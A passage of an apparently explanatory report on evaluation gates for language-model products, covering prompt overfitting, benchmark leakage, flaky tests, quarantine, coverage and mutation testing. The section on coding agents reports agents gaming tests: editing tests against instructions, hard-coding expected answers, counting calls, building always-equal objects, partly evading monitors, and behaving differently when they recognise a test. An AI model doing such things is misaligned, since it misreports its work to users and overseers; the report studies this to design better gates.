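Editing against a suite therefore usually improves the product, but by less than the score suggests. Even the held-out figures may overstate the improvement, because held-out examples often come from the same source as the tuning examples. *TextReg* warns that an optimised prompt can keep doing well on held-out examples while getting worse on harder or slightly different tasks, which customers will eventually bring.

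Tuning can also damage something the suite doesn't score. Han and Kim (2026) tested this with three optimisers in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, and fixed their criteria in advance. On one question-answering benchmark, the prompt also required valid citations in a set output format, but the optimisers were rewarded only for correct answers. Correct answers rose by 21 to 34 points, and citation validity fell by 11 to 42 points.

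Most of the damage came from a limit of 200 tokens (word fragments) on each response, although it looks like Goodhart's law. The optimised prompts made the model reason before answering, so the limit cut off 14% to 47% of responses before any answer appeared. Among the responses that a program could still read, the net damage was within three points of zero. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it was below one point. Missing answers harm customers whatever the cause, so a gate should run with production limits and check the output format separately from the answer. Han and Kim also tried two simple gates against this kind of damage, but neither met the criterion they had set in advance.

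Anthropic faced a related problem with Claude's web search. A suite that tests only whether the model searches when it should can reward a model that searches for almost everything. The team therefore included questions that Claude should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. Finding the right balance took many rounds of changes to the prompts and the suite.

### Training on the test questions

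If a model trains on the test, its score can lose nearly all its meaning. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) shows this with small, older models deliberately trained on public test sets. One version of BART, a 2019 model, scored 92.0% on MMLU, while the best model on the public leaderboard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 80.9%. On LegalBench, a set of legal tasks, it scored 99.9% against a best of 75.7%.

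This can also happen unintentionally. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), which covers 20 benchmarks, reports that some publicly available base models (models before the final stages of training) can reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in the prompt. Giving no credit for the leaked examples lowered some models' scores substantially and changed their ranking. A gate built from public benchmark questions has the same weakness, and switching to a newer model could raise the score through leakage alone.

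Training on questions similar to those in a test has a smaller effect than training on the test questions themselves, but the effect is still large. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its performance on other tasks improved little. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 items scored by a judge model, so the result is weak evidence about the live site. The objection is fair, but many release gates are also fixed sets scored by a judge model. A team that turns production incidents into tasks, as Anthropic advises, should keep the conversations from those incidents out of its training data.

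### Coding agents that can see their tests

Programs overfitted to software tests before language models could write code. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith and colleagues (2015) studied two tools that alter a faulty program until it passes a given set of tests, and checked the repaired programs with independent tests. The tools were unlikely to increase the share of independent tests that a program passed. If a program already passed most of them, a repair was as likely to break something as to fix it. Test suites with higher coverage led to better repairs. The tools did no worse than novice programmers, who also overfitted.

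Those tools had no understanding of the tests, but a modern coding agent can read a test and work out how to satisfy it. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often agents use this ability to pass tests by violating the specification. They altered tests to contradict the written specification and told the agents to follow the specification. A solution that does so must fail the altered tests, so every pass is an exploit. On tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of those in which one expected value was wrong and 54% of those in which two checks contradicted each other. On short programming puzzles with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9%.

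Some agents edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote code that checked for the test's input and returned the expected answer, or that counted how often the test had called it and changed its answer based on the count. A few created objects that evaluated as equal to anything. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all of these methods.

The setup had a large effect on how often agents did this. The table shows results for tasks with contradictory checks:

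| Change to the setup | Agent and tasks | Share of impossible tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, short puzzles | 92% → 1% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 66% → 54% |
| Option to stop and flag the task for a person | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 54% → 9% |
| Option to stop and flag the task for a person | o3, SWE-bench | 49% → 12% |
| Several attempts with feedback on failures | Average of all models, SWE-bench | 33% → 38% |

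The setup in the last row resembles an ordinary release gate, where an agent whose change fails gets the error message and tries again. This setup also raised the pass rate on the normal, solvable tasks from 80% to 83%, so a team would want to keep it. Hiding the tests cut exploits to near zero but also hurt honest performance. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped agents from editing them, but did not stop the other exploits. Letting the agent hand the task to a person looks like the better remedy, although it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

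A second model can monitor for exploits. The monitors that Zhong and colleagues tried caught 86% to 89% of exploits on the short puzzles but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks, which involve several files and are closer to real work.

The tasks behind these percentages had no honest way to pass, so the figures don't estimate how often agents cheat in normal use. The models also date from 2025. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used tasks that agents could solve honestly. Each agent received a written specification and visible tests that checked features one at a time. Hidden tests then checked the same features in combination. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but pass rates were lower on the hidden tests, and the gap was larger for smaller models.

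Zhao and colleagues treat that gap as a measure of reward hacking, where the agent pursues the score instead of the user's goal. *Countdown-Code* (2026) cautions that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones isn't enough to show reward hacking, because the agent may have made an honest mistake in getting the features to work together. The distinction matters less for a release decision, since the visible score overstates how well the software works in either case.

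It can be hard to tell whether an agent is taking a shortcut, even when its reasoning is visible. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes an agent working on Carbon, a software library for handling dates. The agent noticed that its answer of "6 weeks 3 days" did not match the expected output in the visible tests, so it adapted the code to the tests' setup. The paper classes this as overfitting to visible tests. Human programmers also read tests to learn what a function should do, and whether that is a shortcut depends on whether the tests describe the intended behaviour correctly.

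More generally, a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it than in real use, which weakens what a pass shows.

### Tests compared with maintainers' judgement

A solution can pass its tests without gaming them and still be one that maintainers would reject. METR (2026), in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, asked maintainers of open-source projects to review agents' solutions that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them. Tests rarely check whether code is readable or follows a project's conventions, so a gate that relies on tests alone does not protect those qualities.

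SWE-bench Verified also rejected correct solutions. OpenAI found this in many of the tests it audited, and said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, partly for this reason and partly because models had seen some of the problems in training. A model could therefore pass by remembering a solution.

The coding company Cognition tries to measure acceptability directly with *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), which grades changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. In a comparison that Anthropic published in November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 49.1%. Leading models had passed 80% on SWE-bench Verified a year earlier, but the two benchmarks differ in their tasks as well as their grading, so the gap doesn't show how much maintainers' standards alone lower a score.

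### Why the results differ so much

How much a test score is inflated depends on how much of the test a person or program can build into the system. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) tested two extremes on the same data, using the test set only to choose a model's settings and training the model on it directly. They trained 36,000 models on image and language tasks and, in each run, chose among 30 random combinations of settings, such as how fast the model learns. Choosing on the test set instead of a separate validation set inflated the score, but in 20 of the 24 comparisons reported in the main text, the average inflation was smaller than the normal variation between runs. On the two image benchmarks, it made no difference in more than 40% of runs, nearly always because both methods picked the same settings. Models trained on the test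 data scored between 98.9% and 100%.

Choosing one of 30 options can convey at most about five bits of information about the test set, whereas a neural network's weights can store every answer. A prompt's capacity is between the two. A few thousand words can include a hint for each of 200 tasks, so the damage to the measurement depends on whether the engineer writes general instructions or hints.

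Fregonara and colleagues consider this kind of tuning relatively benign because the ranking of models barely changes if everyone does it. But a release gate with a fixed threshold depends on the score itself, so an accurate ranking isn't enough. Comparing a candidate with a baseline is safer, but only if both have had about the same amount of tuning, and a new candidate has often had more. Earlier research reviewed in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that scores were especially likely to drop between validation and test with about 1,000 observations or fewer, and most release suites are smaller than that.

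Blum and Hardt attribute harmless reuse to developers responding only to clear improvements. That explanation holds less well when a benchmark reports several scores. Allouah and Duchi (2026) show in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that a version can then set a record on one score without being better overall. They also tried a similar majority-vote attack on four language-model benchmarks, submitting thousands of random rules for choosing which of two models answers each question.

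The gap between the reused and held-out scores, taken at the 90th percentile of trials, averaged 4.1 points when the attacker saw only new records in the overall score. It averaged 8.4 points when the attacker saw the separate scores of every version that no earlier version had beaten on all of them. On HELM Lite, one of the benchmarks, the same change raised the share of trials in which the attacker falsely took first place from under 1% to 99%. These were deliberate attacks with up to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has this problem. A human team is unlikely to submit that many versions to a gate that reports a score for each slice, but an automated optimiser could.

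Access to the tests also matters. Kaggle's entrants could not see the answers or change the scoring, while many agents in *ImpossibleBench* could edit the tests they had to pass. The mild results therefore apply best to a large test set that developers cannot read or alter, with a single overall score and a limited number of similar candidates, but a typical product suite meets few of these conditions.

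A hidden suite of 100 comparable tasks would also let the shop check for overfitting by comparing scores on the two suites. Under the equal-rate assumption, chance alone gives the difference a standard deviation of about 3.3 points, so a single gap would have to exceed about 6.5 points to be unlikely by chance. Checking whether the gap widens over many releases is a more sensitive test, because any difference in difficulty between the suites stays the same.

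## Field studies of flaky tests in conventional software

An engineer whose change fails the gate may rerun the tests instead of tuning anything, and in conventional software that is often right. Flaky tests, which can pass and fail on the same version of the code, have long been a problem for software companies. Several companies have published figures on how common their flaky tests are and how they handle them, and researchers have studied what happens when developers stop trusting test results.

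### What makes an ordinary test flaky

*An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests* (Luo, Hariri and colleagues, 2014) searched the change histories of the Apache Software Foundation's open-source projects for repairs of flaky tests. It examined 201 likely repairs from 51 projects and identified the cause of the flakiness in 161. In 74 of these, the test started an operation and did not wait properly for the result. For example, a test of the database HBase started a server, paused for two seconds and checked that the server was online. The test failed whenever the server took longer than that to come online.

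Another 32 cases came from concurrency, where parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with each other. In 19 cases, the result depended on the order in which the tests ran. Several tests of the data-storage system Hadoop read a file that another test was supposed to write first, but the testing tool did not guarantee that order. The remaining cases had less common causes, such as network connections, the system clock and random numbers.

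Lam, Muşlu and colleagues (2020) also found that poor waiting was the most common cause at Microsoft, but the mix of causes varies between products. In *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System*, Berndt, Bach and Baltes (2026) used three language models to sort 559 reports of repaired flaky tests in SAP's database HANA. Concurrency was the most common cause, at 23%, followed by tests running out of time, at 16%. Until early 2024, developers set the time limit for each of HANA's larger tests close to that test's average running time, so a slow machine could make it fail.

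### Why most failures in a large suite are false alarms

*Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) reports that about 1.5% of test runs at Google gave a flaky result. Almost 16% of the tests were flaky to some degree. About 84% of the changes from passing to failing involved a flaky test.

Luo and colleagues report that a few years earlier, flaky tests caused only 4.56% of Google's 1.6 million test failures a day. That figure counts every failure, while the 84% counts only changes from pass to fail. A test that is really broken fails on every run until someone repairs it, so it produces many failures but only one such change. The two figures would agree if each real breakage lasted about 110 runs and each flaky failure only one. The 84% is more relevant to a gate, which mostly has to handle new failures. It does not mean that 84% of new failures were false, since a flaky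 test can also fail because of a real fault.

A later Google post reports that about 63,000 tests had a flaky run in a given week, less than 2% of the total. This is compatible with the 16% figure if many flaky tests rarely fail. The post also reports that larger tests were much more likely to be flaky.

Even a low flake rate per test is a serious problem when every test has to pass. In Micco's example, a project has 1,000 tests and 1.5% of results are flaky, so about 15 tests will fail on a typical run. The table shows what happens at lower rates, assuming that tests fail independently, one change in 20 is harmful, and the suite catches every harmful change.

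| Random failure rate per test | Harmless changes blocked | Share of blocks that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | Nearly all | 95% |
| 0.1% | 63% | 92% |
| 0.01% | 10% | 64% |

To block no more than 5% of harmless changes, each test could fail at random only about once in 20,000 runs.

In practice, flaky tests often fail together, which makes the problem somewhat smaller. In *Systemic Flakiness*, Parry, Hilton and colleagues (2025) analysed 10,000 runs of test suites from 24 Java projects, which contained 810 flaky tests. Three-quarters of the flaky tests belonged to clusters that tended to fail in the same runs, and the clusters averaged 13.5 tests each. The main causes were network problems and unstable external services.

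Suppose three-quarters of the 1,000 tests always fail in groups of that size and the rest fail alone. At a random failure rate of 0.1%, the gate blocks 26% of harmless changes instead of 63%, but 83% of its blocks are still false alarms. Clusters also reduce the work of repairs, because fixing one unreliable connection can fix a dozen tests.

### Reruns, quarantine and flakiness scores

The simplest remedy is to run a failed test again. SAP reruns it three times, and the Chromium team, which develops the open-source browser that Google Chrome is based on, reruns it up to five times. Google lets developers mark a test as flaky and then reports a failure only if that test fails three times in a row.

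Reruns still catch any fault that makes a test fail every time, but they take longer. In Micco's example, a 15-minute test takes 45 minutes to reveal a real breakage. Reruns usually miss intermittent faults. If a concurrency bug makes a test fail on half its runs, Google's rule catches it one time in eight and Chromium's one time in 64. Micco adds that Google's rule encourages developers to ignore flakiness in their own tests.

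Reruns also help little when the cause of failure outlasts them. If an outside service is down for an hour, all five attempts will probably fail.

Quarantine removes a flaky test from the blocking set. Google has a tool that does this automatically when a test becomes too flaky and files a bug report so someone repairs it. If 160 of a project's 1,000 tests cause all the random failures, quarantining them leaves 840 tests that almost never block a harmless change. But the gate can no longer catch faults that only the quarantined tests would detect, including faults unrelated to the flakiness.

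A flaky test can be a sign of a fault in the product. In Luo and colleagues' sample, 24% of the repairs changed the program, either alone or along with the test, and 94% of those fixed a real bug. This means that more than one in five of the repaired tests were flaky in connection with a real bug, though the share may differ among flaky tests that nobody repaired. Micco said in reply to a reader of Google's 2016 post that the company kept no accurate count of how often flaky tests hid real bugs.

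Quarantine can also last a long time. Luo and colleagues found that a flaky test took an average of 388 days to fix.

Other teams keep unreliable tests out of the blocking set from the start. One reader of Google's post described running every new test in a loop for a week before letting it block anything. That should work well for conventional tests, because 78% of the flaky tests in Luo and colleagues' sample had been flaky since they were written.

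Facebook's *Probabilistic Flakiness* (2020) replaces the label "flaky" with a score, on the grounds that every real test is flaky to some extent. The model gives each test two unknown probabilities. One is the probability that the test fails because of a lasting problem, such as broken code or a faulty outside service. The other, the flakiness score, is the probability that it fails when there is no such problem.

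The history of retries is enough to estimate both probabilities. Suppose the first is 2% and the second is 5%, and the system retries each failure once. In 1,000 runs, about 931 will pass on the first attempt, 47 will fail and then pass, and 22 will fail twice. Facebook uses Bayesian inference to find which pairs of probabilities fit counts like these. The method needs no extra test runs and also shows how uncertain the estimate is.

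When a test's score rises, its owner gets a repair ticket. If the test gets much worse or the owner does not fix it in time, Facebook stops running it on new changes. The score thus determines which tests are quarantined, and the gate misses the problems those tests would have caught, as with any other form of quarantine. But owners have a reason to repair their tests, since they rely on them to stop colleagues from breaking their code.

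Facebook also found that repairing tests cannot remove all flakiness, because even the simplest possible test has some that comes from the testing framework. This minimum was well below 1% for small tests of single functions, but as high as 10% in some frameworks for testing a whole product.

The model treats a failure as spurious if the test then passes on the same version, so an intermittent bug in the product counts as flakiness in the test. Facebook based this assumption on its engineers' habit of trusting passes and retrying failures. The company admits that it has no good theoretical explanation for the habit.

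Teams can also run slow or unreliable tests after a change has merged. Google runs tests both before and after merging, and uses the later results to help decide whether a project is ready for release. Running a flaky test after the merge keeps it from holding up an engineer, but real faults can then enter the shared code, where other people build on them. These faults are also harder to trace because, as Micco notes, people often wait for further runs before believing a new failure, and more changes that could be the cause arrive in the meantime.

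### Real faults caught by flaky tests in Chromium

In *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures*, Haben, Habchi and colleagues (2023) measured what a team would lose by dismissing its flaky tests. They collected the results of 10,000 consecutive Chromium builds over nine months in 2022, covering about 200,000 tests. If a test failed and then passed on a rerun, Chromium's system recorded it as flaky and let the build pass. If it failed on every attempt, the build failed, and Haben and colleagues counted the failure as a real fault.

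Every Chromium build in the study contained flaky tests, and 2,415 builds failed. Of the 2,343 tests that revealed a fault, 897 (38%) had been flaky in at least one other build. In 1,766 of the failing builds (73%), only these tests revealed the fault. Chromium would have passed those builds if it had dismissed all failures from tests with any record of flakiness.

The loss from a sensible quarantine rule is probably smaller. A single flaky result in nine months was enough to put a test in the flaky group, whereas a real rule would set a higher threshold. Some of the "faults" may also have been random failures, as Haben and colleagues acknowledge. A test that randomly fails half the time will fail six attempts in a row in one build out of 64. With 18 independent tests like that, about a quarter of builds would fail with no fault present, roughly the share that did fail. The study cannot show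 how many tests were that unreliable.

Haben and colleagues also cite a more encouraging case, in which Apple ranked its tests by how erratically their results changed and used the ranking to cut flakiness by 44% while losing less than 1% of fault detection. How much fault detection a team loses when it deals with flaky tests therefore depends heavily on how selective it is.

Another option is to train a program to predict which failures are flaky. Haben and colleagues trained a popular method, which uses the words in a test's code, on the first 8,000 builds and tested it on the rest. Of the failures it labeled flaky, 99.2% were flaky, but it also labeled 76% of the real faults as flaky.

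Both figures are possible because few failures came from real faults. The last 2,000 builds had 217,503 flaky failures and 2,320 real ones, so a program that labeled every failure flaky would have been right 98.9% of the time. Haben and colleagues then trained the method on individual failures instead of tests. A third version also used how long each run took and how often the test had been flaky before.

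| Training data | Real failures dismissed as flaky | Flaky failures flagged as real |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 76% | 1.1% (about 2,400) |
| Individual failures | 20% | 8.7% (about 18,900) |
| Individual failures, with run times and history | 42% | 1.3% (about 2,800) |

The second version misses the fewest faults, but developers would have to look into about ten flaky failures for every real one it flagged. Haben and colleagues concluded that none of these versions was good enough for Chromium to use. The results come from one browser project, with many tests of web pages, and might differ elsewhere.

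### How developers respond to an unreliable gate

Flaky tests are routine for many developers. *A Survey of Flaky Tests* (Parry, Kapfhammer and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which 15% of developers dealt with them daily, another 24% weekly and 20% monthly. The direct burden can be modest. *Systemic Flakiness* cites a case study in which one company's developers spent about 1.3% of their time repairing flaky tests.

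The larger risk is that developers stop paying attention to failures. Micco says it was quite common at Google to ignore legitimate failures in flaky tests, and that some developers dismissed a failure as flaky and later found that their code had caused it. *Surveying the Developer Experience of Flaky Tests* (Parry, Kapfhammer and colleagues, 2022) found that developers who encounter flaky tests more often may be more likely to ignore potentially genuine failures. This is a correlation between survey answers, so it does not prove that flaky tests cause developers to ignore failures.

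Some developers respond to a flaky test by deleting it. The survey of flaky-test research describes a test from the machine-learning library PySyft that required a program to load 10,000 data points in under a second. Whether it passed depended on the speed of the machine, and the developers eventually removed it. Removing it ended the false alarms but left nothing to catch a change that made loading much slower.

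Others release the software despite the failures. *The impact of failing, flaky, and high failure tests* compares builds of the Firefox browser. Builds that passed every test had a median of two crash reports. Builds with at least one failing test had a median of 508 for beta versions and 291 for production versions. But a build with more users gets more crash reports even if it is no worse, so ignored test failures may explain only part of the gap.

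Builds can also stay broken for days. In *Continuous Integration Theater*, Felidré, Furtado and colleagues (2019) studied 1,270 open-source projects that used an automated testing service between 2012 and 2016. They found that 85% of the projects had at least one build that stayed broken for more than four days. This figure sounds worse than it is, because they chose four days as the length that three-quarters of all breakages in their data did not exceed. A project with ten typical breakages would therefore have a 94% chance of at least one lasting more than four days.

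Breakages lasted about 20 days on average in projects with under 1,000 lines of code, but one or two days in large projects. Felidré and colleagues suggest that large projects have more people to make repairs and more users who suffer from a broken version. A gate may therefore work best where somebody has the time and a reason to respond to it.

*Monitoring Continuous Integration Practices in Industry* (2025) instead tracks the median time that builds stay broken in each period, so one long breakage has little effect on the result. But the measure is zero when no build breaks, so a team could improve its score by removing its most demanding tests.

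*Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?* (2026) separates flaky failures from unrelated failures, which are legitimate and do not vary from run to run, but were not caused by the engineer's change. If a colleague has already broken the shared code, for instance, every later change may fail the same test. Rerunning the test won't help, but running it on the version without the engineer's change will show that the problem was already there.

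### When the product itself varies

Much of this experience applies to language-model suites. Files left over from earlier trials make later results depend on what ran before, much as test results in Hadoop depended on the order of the tests. A model provider's update can make every pull request fail at once, just as a colleague's broken code can. Engineers will probably learn to ignore frequent false alarms from these suites too, although the studies looked only at conventional software.

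The main difference between conventional tests and language model evaluations is what a mixed result means. In conventional software, the test is usually at fault. About three-quarters of the repairs in Luo and colleagues' sample left the product unchanged. A language model's answers vary by design. If the support assistant handles a refund correctly in four conversations out of five, the task will look flaky, but the result accurately shows that one customer in five gets the wrong answer. Rerunning the task until it passes hides these failures, and under Facebook's model they would count as flakiness in the test.

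Quarantine is especially harmful here. In the version of the shop's suite where 160 tasks always pass and 40 pass 60% of the time, the average score is 92%. After ten runs, nearly all of the 40 would have passed at least once and failed at least once. A team that quarantined them would raise its score to 100% without changing the assistant. If an edit then cut the pass rate on those 40 tasks from 60% to 40%, the true rate on the full suite would fall to 88%, but the team's score would stay at 100% because the remaining 160 tasks would still all pass.

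Only the 40 variable tasks can detect this regression. If the gate blocked whenever 18 or fewer of them passed, it would catch the decline about four times in five and block an unchanged assistant about one time in 25. Variable tasks therefore belong in the blocking set, but the gate should use their pass rate instead of requiring each one to pass. A trial week for new tasks is still useful because it gives the team a first estimate of that rate.

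Some variation comes from the test itself, such as a judge model's inconsistent verdicts, and the team should remove it where it can. If the log shows that the test machine ran out of memory, the team can reasonably discard the trial and rerun it, provided it has listed such errors in advance and applies the rule to passes as well as failures. Timeouts are harder to classify. A timeout that occurs only on an overloaded test machine is noise, but if the model provider's service is just as slow in production, customers have to wait too.

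## Studies of test coverage and what gating does to it

Quarantining a test leaves a gap in what the suite can catch, and the score doesn't show it. Conventional software teams look for such gaps with code coverage, the share of a program's code that runs during its tests. *Code coverage at Google* (Ivankovic, Just and Fraser, 2019) reports that Google computes coverage for a billion lines of code a day and uses it when engineers review each other's changes.

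### Running a line does not check it

A test can run all of a program's code and check none of it:

```
def refund(price, days):
    fee = 5 if days > 14 else 0
    return price - fee

def test_refund():
    refund(40, 3)
    refund(40, 20)
```

The function calculates a customer's refund, subtracting a fee of 5 if the goods come back after more than 14 days. The test calls it for an early return and a late one, so every line and both branches run, and coverage is 100%. But the test doesn't check the refund amounts. If an engineer types a plus instead of the minus, the shop pays 45 for the late return instead of 35, and the test still passes because it can fail only if the function crashes.

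Checking that the two answers are 40 and 35 would catch this mistake, although coverage would stay at 100%. The test would still miss a change from `> 14` to `>= 14`, which charges the fee a day too early, because neither call uses day 14.

### How well coverage predicts fault detection

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, measured the relationship between coverage and fault detection in five open-source Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines. They built 31,000 test suites from random subsets of the developers' own tests, with 1,000 suites at each of several sizes from 3 tests to 3,000. They then made thousands of mutants of each program, which are copies with one small planted fault, and counted how many each suite detected.

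Inozemtseva and Holmes found a rank correlation of 0.79 to 0.95 between a suite's coverage and the share of all mutants it detected, where 1 would mean that both measures put the suites in the same order. Suite size explains part of this correlation, because larger suites run more code and also detect more faults. Among suites of equal size, the correlation was usually moderate. It was usually low when they counted only the mutants in code that the suite ran, which better measures how thoroughly a suite checks what it covers.

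Results differed a lot between programs. For Joda Time, a library for handling dates, the correlation fell from at least 0.80 to about zero once suite size was fixed. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, which is still useful. For the database HSQLDB, suites with higher coverage detected a smaller share of the faults in the code they ran, because some tests ran a lot of code and checked little of it.

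Stricter kinds of coverage, which count branches or combinations of conditions, predicted fault detection no better than line coverage did. US aviation rules require a strict kind for the most critical aircraft software, and Inozemtseva and Holmes suggest that this may raise costs without necessarily improving quality. They conclude that low coverage can reveal under-tested code, but that a fixed percentage should not be a quality target.

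Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) argue in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* that holding suite size fixed is a mistake. Holmes is a co-author, as is Rahul Gopinath, whose 2014 study of 250 Java projects found a strong correlation between coverage and fault detection.

Their main objection is that developers write tests for a new feature or an untested branch, and the size of the suite follows from that rather than from a target such as 100 tests. If coverage helps by prompting people to write more tests, comparing only suites of equal size leaves out part of the benefit. The number of tests is also somewhat arbitrary, since a developer can split one long test into ten without checking anything new.

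They also show that correlations can mislead when the outcome is whether a suite caught one particular fault. In one example from the Closure compiler, 23 of 6,068 tests detect the fault, so a suite made of a random tenth of the tests catches it 91% of the time. With so few misses, the correlation could not exceed about 0.56 however good the measure was. This is less of a problem for Inozemtseva and Holmes, who measured what share of many faults each suite detected.

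Chen and colleagues then ran a comparison closer to how people build suites, using 231 real faults from Java projects. They added tests one at a time, keeping a test only if it ran new code, and compared the resulting suites with random suites of the same size. The suites built for coverage were more likely to detect the fault. They also did at least as well as suites built to detect mutants, until there was no new code left to run. The best method was to use coverage first and then switch to mutants.

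Coverage did worse as a guide to removing tests. When Chen and colleagues cut suites down while preserving coverage, the suites lost much of their ability to detect the fault. Most suites kept that ability when they were cut down so that they still detected the same mutants. A team that trims a slow blocking suite without changing its coverage may therefore have weakened it considerably.

Although the two papers differ on method, their findings can be reconciled. Looking for code that no test runs is a good way to choose the next test, but a high coverage percentage doesn't show that the existing tests check much. Neither experiment shows what happens when a gate requires a minimum percentage, because the suites came from tests that developers had already written for other reasons.

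### Mutation testing at Google

Mutation testing would expose the empty refund test, since the test passes on any altered version of the code, or mutant, that doesn't crash. In SE Radio's *Goran Petrovic on Mutation Testing at Google* (2024), the Google engineer Goran Petrović describes the method as a step beyond line coverage. Fraser, Ivanković and Just (2021), in *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale*, call it one of the strongest ways to judge a suite, but say that people long considered it impractical because a program has so many possible mutants. The tool that Inozemtseva and Holmes used made 30,779 mutants for the Closure compiler alone.

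The practical answer was to give up on detecting every mutant. *An Industrial Application of Mutation Testing* says that goal takes too many resources and that a developer's rational aim is just to improve the suite. Developers also see writing tests for code outside their current change as an unwelcome diversion, so the method works better as part of reviewing each change. A reviewer might see, for example, that no test fails when `> 14` becomes `>= 14` in the refund function.

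Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, describe planted faults, called mutants, as concrete suggestions for new tests. A coverage percentage is less specific. In a follow-up, Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2023) say that developers write more tests when they see actionable undetected mutants, so modern tools show only a few valuable ones. Developers can leave a mutant undetected, so the mutants serve as advice rather than a gate.

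### Mandatory coverage thresholds

Engineers have long disagreed about whether to enforce a test coverage percentage. Ivanković (2014) describes some who want a minimum for all code, others who use coverage only to find areas that need more tests, and a third group who think measuring coverage is harmful because it creates false confidence.

Arguelles, Ivanković and Bender (2020) set out Google's position, which is between these views. Google's general guideline is that 60% coverage is acceptable, 75% commendable and 90% exemplary, but the owners of each product decide how much it needs. Arguelles and colleagues warn that engineers may treat a target "like a checkbox" and stop once they reach it, even when more tests would be sensible. According to a summary by BestHub, they also favour gates that keep code below the team's standard out of production, and consider about 99% coverage reasonable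 for the code in a single commit.

A coverage threshold for the whole program can block an improvement. Suppose the tests run 800 of a program's 1,000 lines and the gate requires 80%. An engineer rewrites 100 tested lines as 50 tested lines that do the same thing. Coverage falls to 750 out of 950, or 79%, and the gate blocks the change even though the engineer added no untested code. A threshold that applies only to changed lines avoids this problem.

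Neither kind of threshold distinguishes a real test from an empty one. An engineer who is a few lines short can meet the threshold by adding a test like the one for refunds. The checkbox warning comes from experience and does not show how often engineers do this. An evaluation suite has the same weakness. If a gate requires five tasks for every feature, a team can meet the requirement by writing one complaint and rephrasing it four times.

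Better information can help without a stricter rule. *Productive Coverage* (Ivanković, Petrović and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google tool that makes coverage reports easier to act on. In the paper's evaluation, the tool improved test quality compared with a strong baseline and didn't slow developers down when writing code. Google staff evaluated their own company's tool, but the result fits the experience with mutants.

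### How blocking can narrow an evaluation suite

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of an evaluation suite before and after it began to block releases, so the argument that blocking narrows a suite rests partly on documented practice and partly on inference.

The standards a test must meet to enter a gate are documented. OpenShift, for example, limits random failures to 1%, and Anthropic recommends using code graders where possible and choosing tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. A test of the amount of a refund easily meets these standards, but a test of the sincerity of an apology may not. This suggests that behaviours like sincerity end up in advisory reports or go untested. That is an inference, but such gaps do occur, as OpenAI's missing test for flattery in April 2025 shows.

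Random variation alone is not a good reason to keep such tasks out of a gate, since the gate can use their combined pass rate. Experts' disagreement about what counts as a good tone is harder to handle, because more trials won't settle it.

Past incidents can also come to make up much of a suite if the team follows Anthropic's advice to turn each one into a task. If the shop adds three such tasks a week to its 200, they will make up 44% of the suite after a year. Anthropic notes that user feedback is sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems. Customers rarely report an answer that is wrong in a way they like or can't detect, so the suite may miss such errors. The practice of turning incidents into tasks is documented, but this blind spot is an inference.

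There is good evidence that tests become saturated, meaning that the system passes nearly all the solvable tasks. Anthropic reports that the code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because Qodo's short coding tests did not capture the model's gains on longer tasks. Saturated tasks can still catch regressions, but they do harm when a gate averages their results with those of all the other tasks.

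Suppose the shop adds 200 tasks that the assistant always passes to its original 200, on which it scores 92%. The overall score rises to 96%. With the threshold still at 90%, the score on the original tasks could fall to 80% before the gate blocked a release. Scoring the two groups separately would prevent this without deleting any tasks.

Adding hard tasks lowers the score and can block the team's own release. If the shop adds ten tasks that the assistant passes only 30% of the time, its expected score falls from 92% to 89%. The unchanged assistant would then miss the 90% threshold on about 64% of runs instead of 12%. Teams may respond by leaving such tasks out, but this is an inference. The nearest evidence is from conventional software, where PySyft's developers deleted their unreliable speed test. Anthropic's separation of capability and regression evaluations would reduce the problem,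 because hard tasks could stay advisory until the assistant usually passed them.

### How blocking can widen a suite

A gate also gives people a reason to maintain tests, as the owners of blocking jobs at OpenShift and of flaky tests at Facebook do. A task added after an incident may do nothing if nobody owns it or runs it regularly. If the task can block a release, somebody will notice when the same problem returns.

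After trying several ways of maintaining its evaluations, Anthropic found that a dedicated team should own the infrastructure, while product teams and subject experts write most of the tasks. It also encourages product managers and salespeople, who know what customers ask for, to contribute tasks with the help of a coding agent. This may weaken the incentive to avoid hard tasks, since a salesperson's own work doesn't have to pass the gate.

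These are one company's conclusions about what worked, without figures on how many useful tasks each arrangement produced. There is stronger evidence that people write more or better tests when they see what is missing, but it comes from Google's code reviews, where mutants and coverage reports are only suggestions. A team may therefore be able to widen its suite without letting every new task block a release.

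### What coverage could mean for a language-model system

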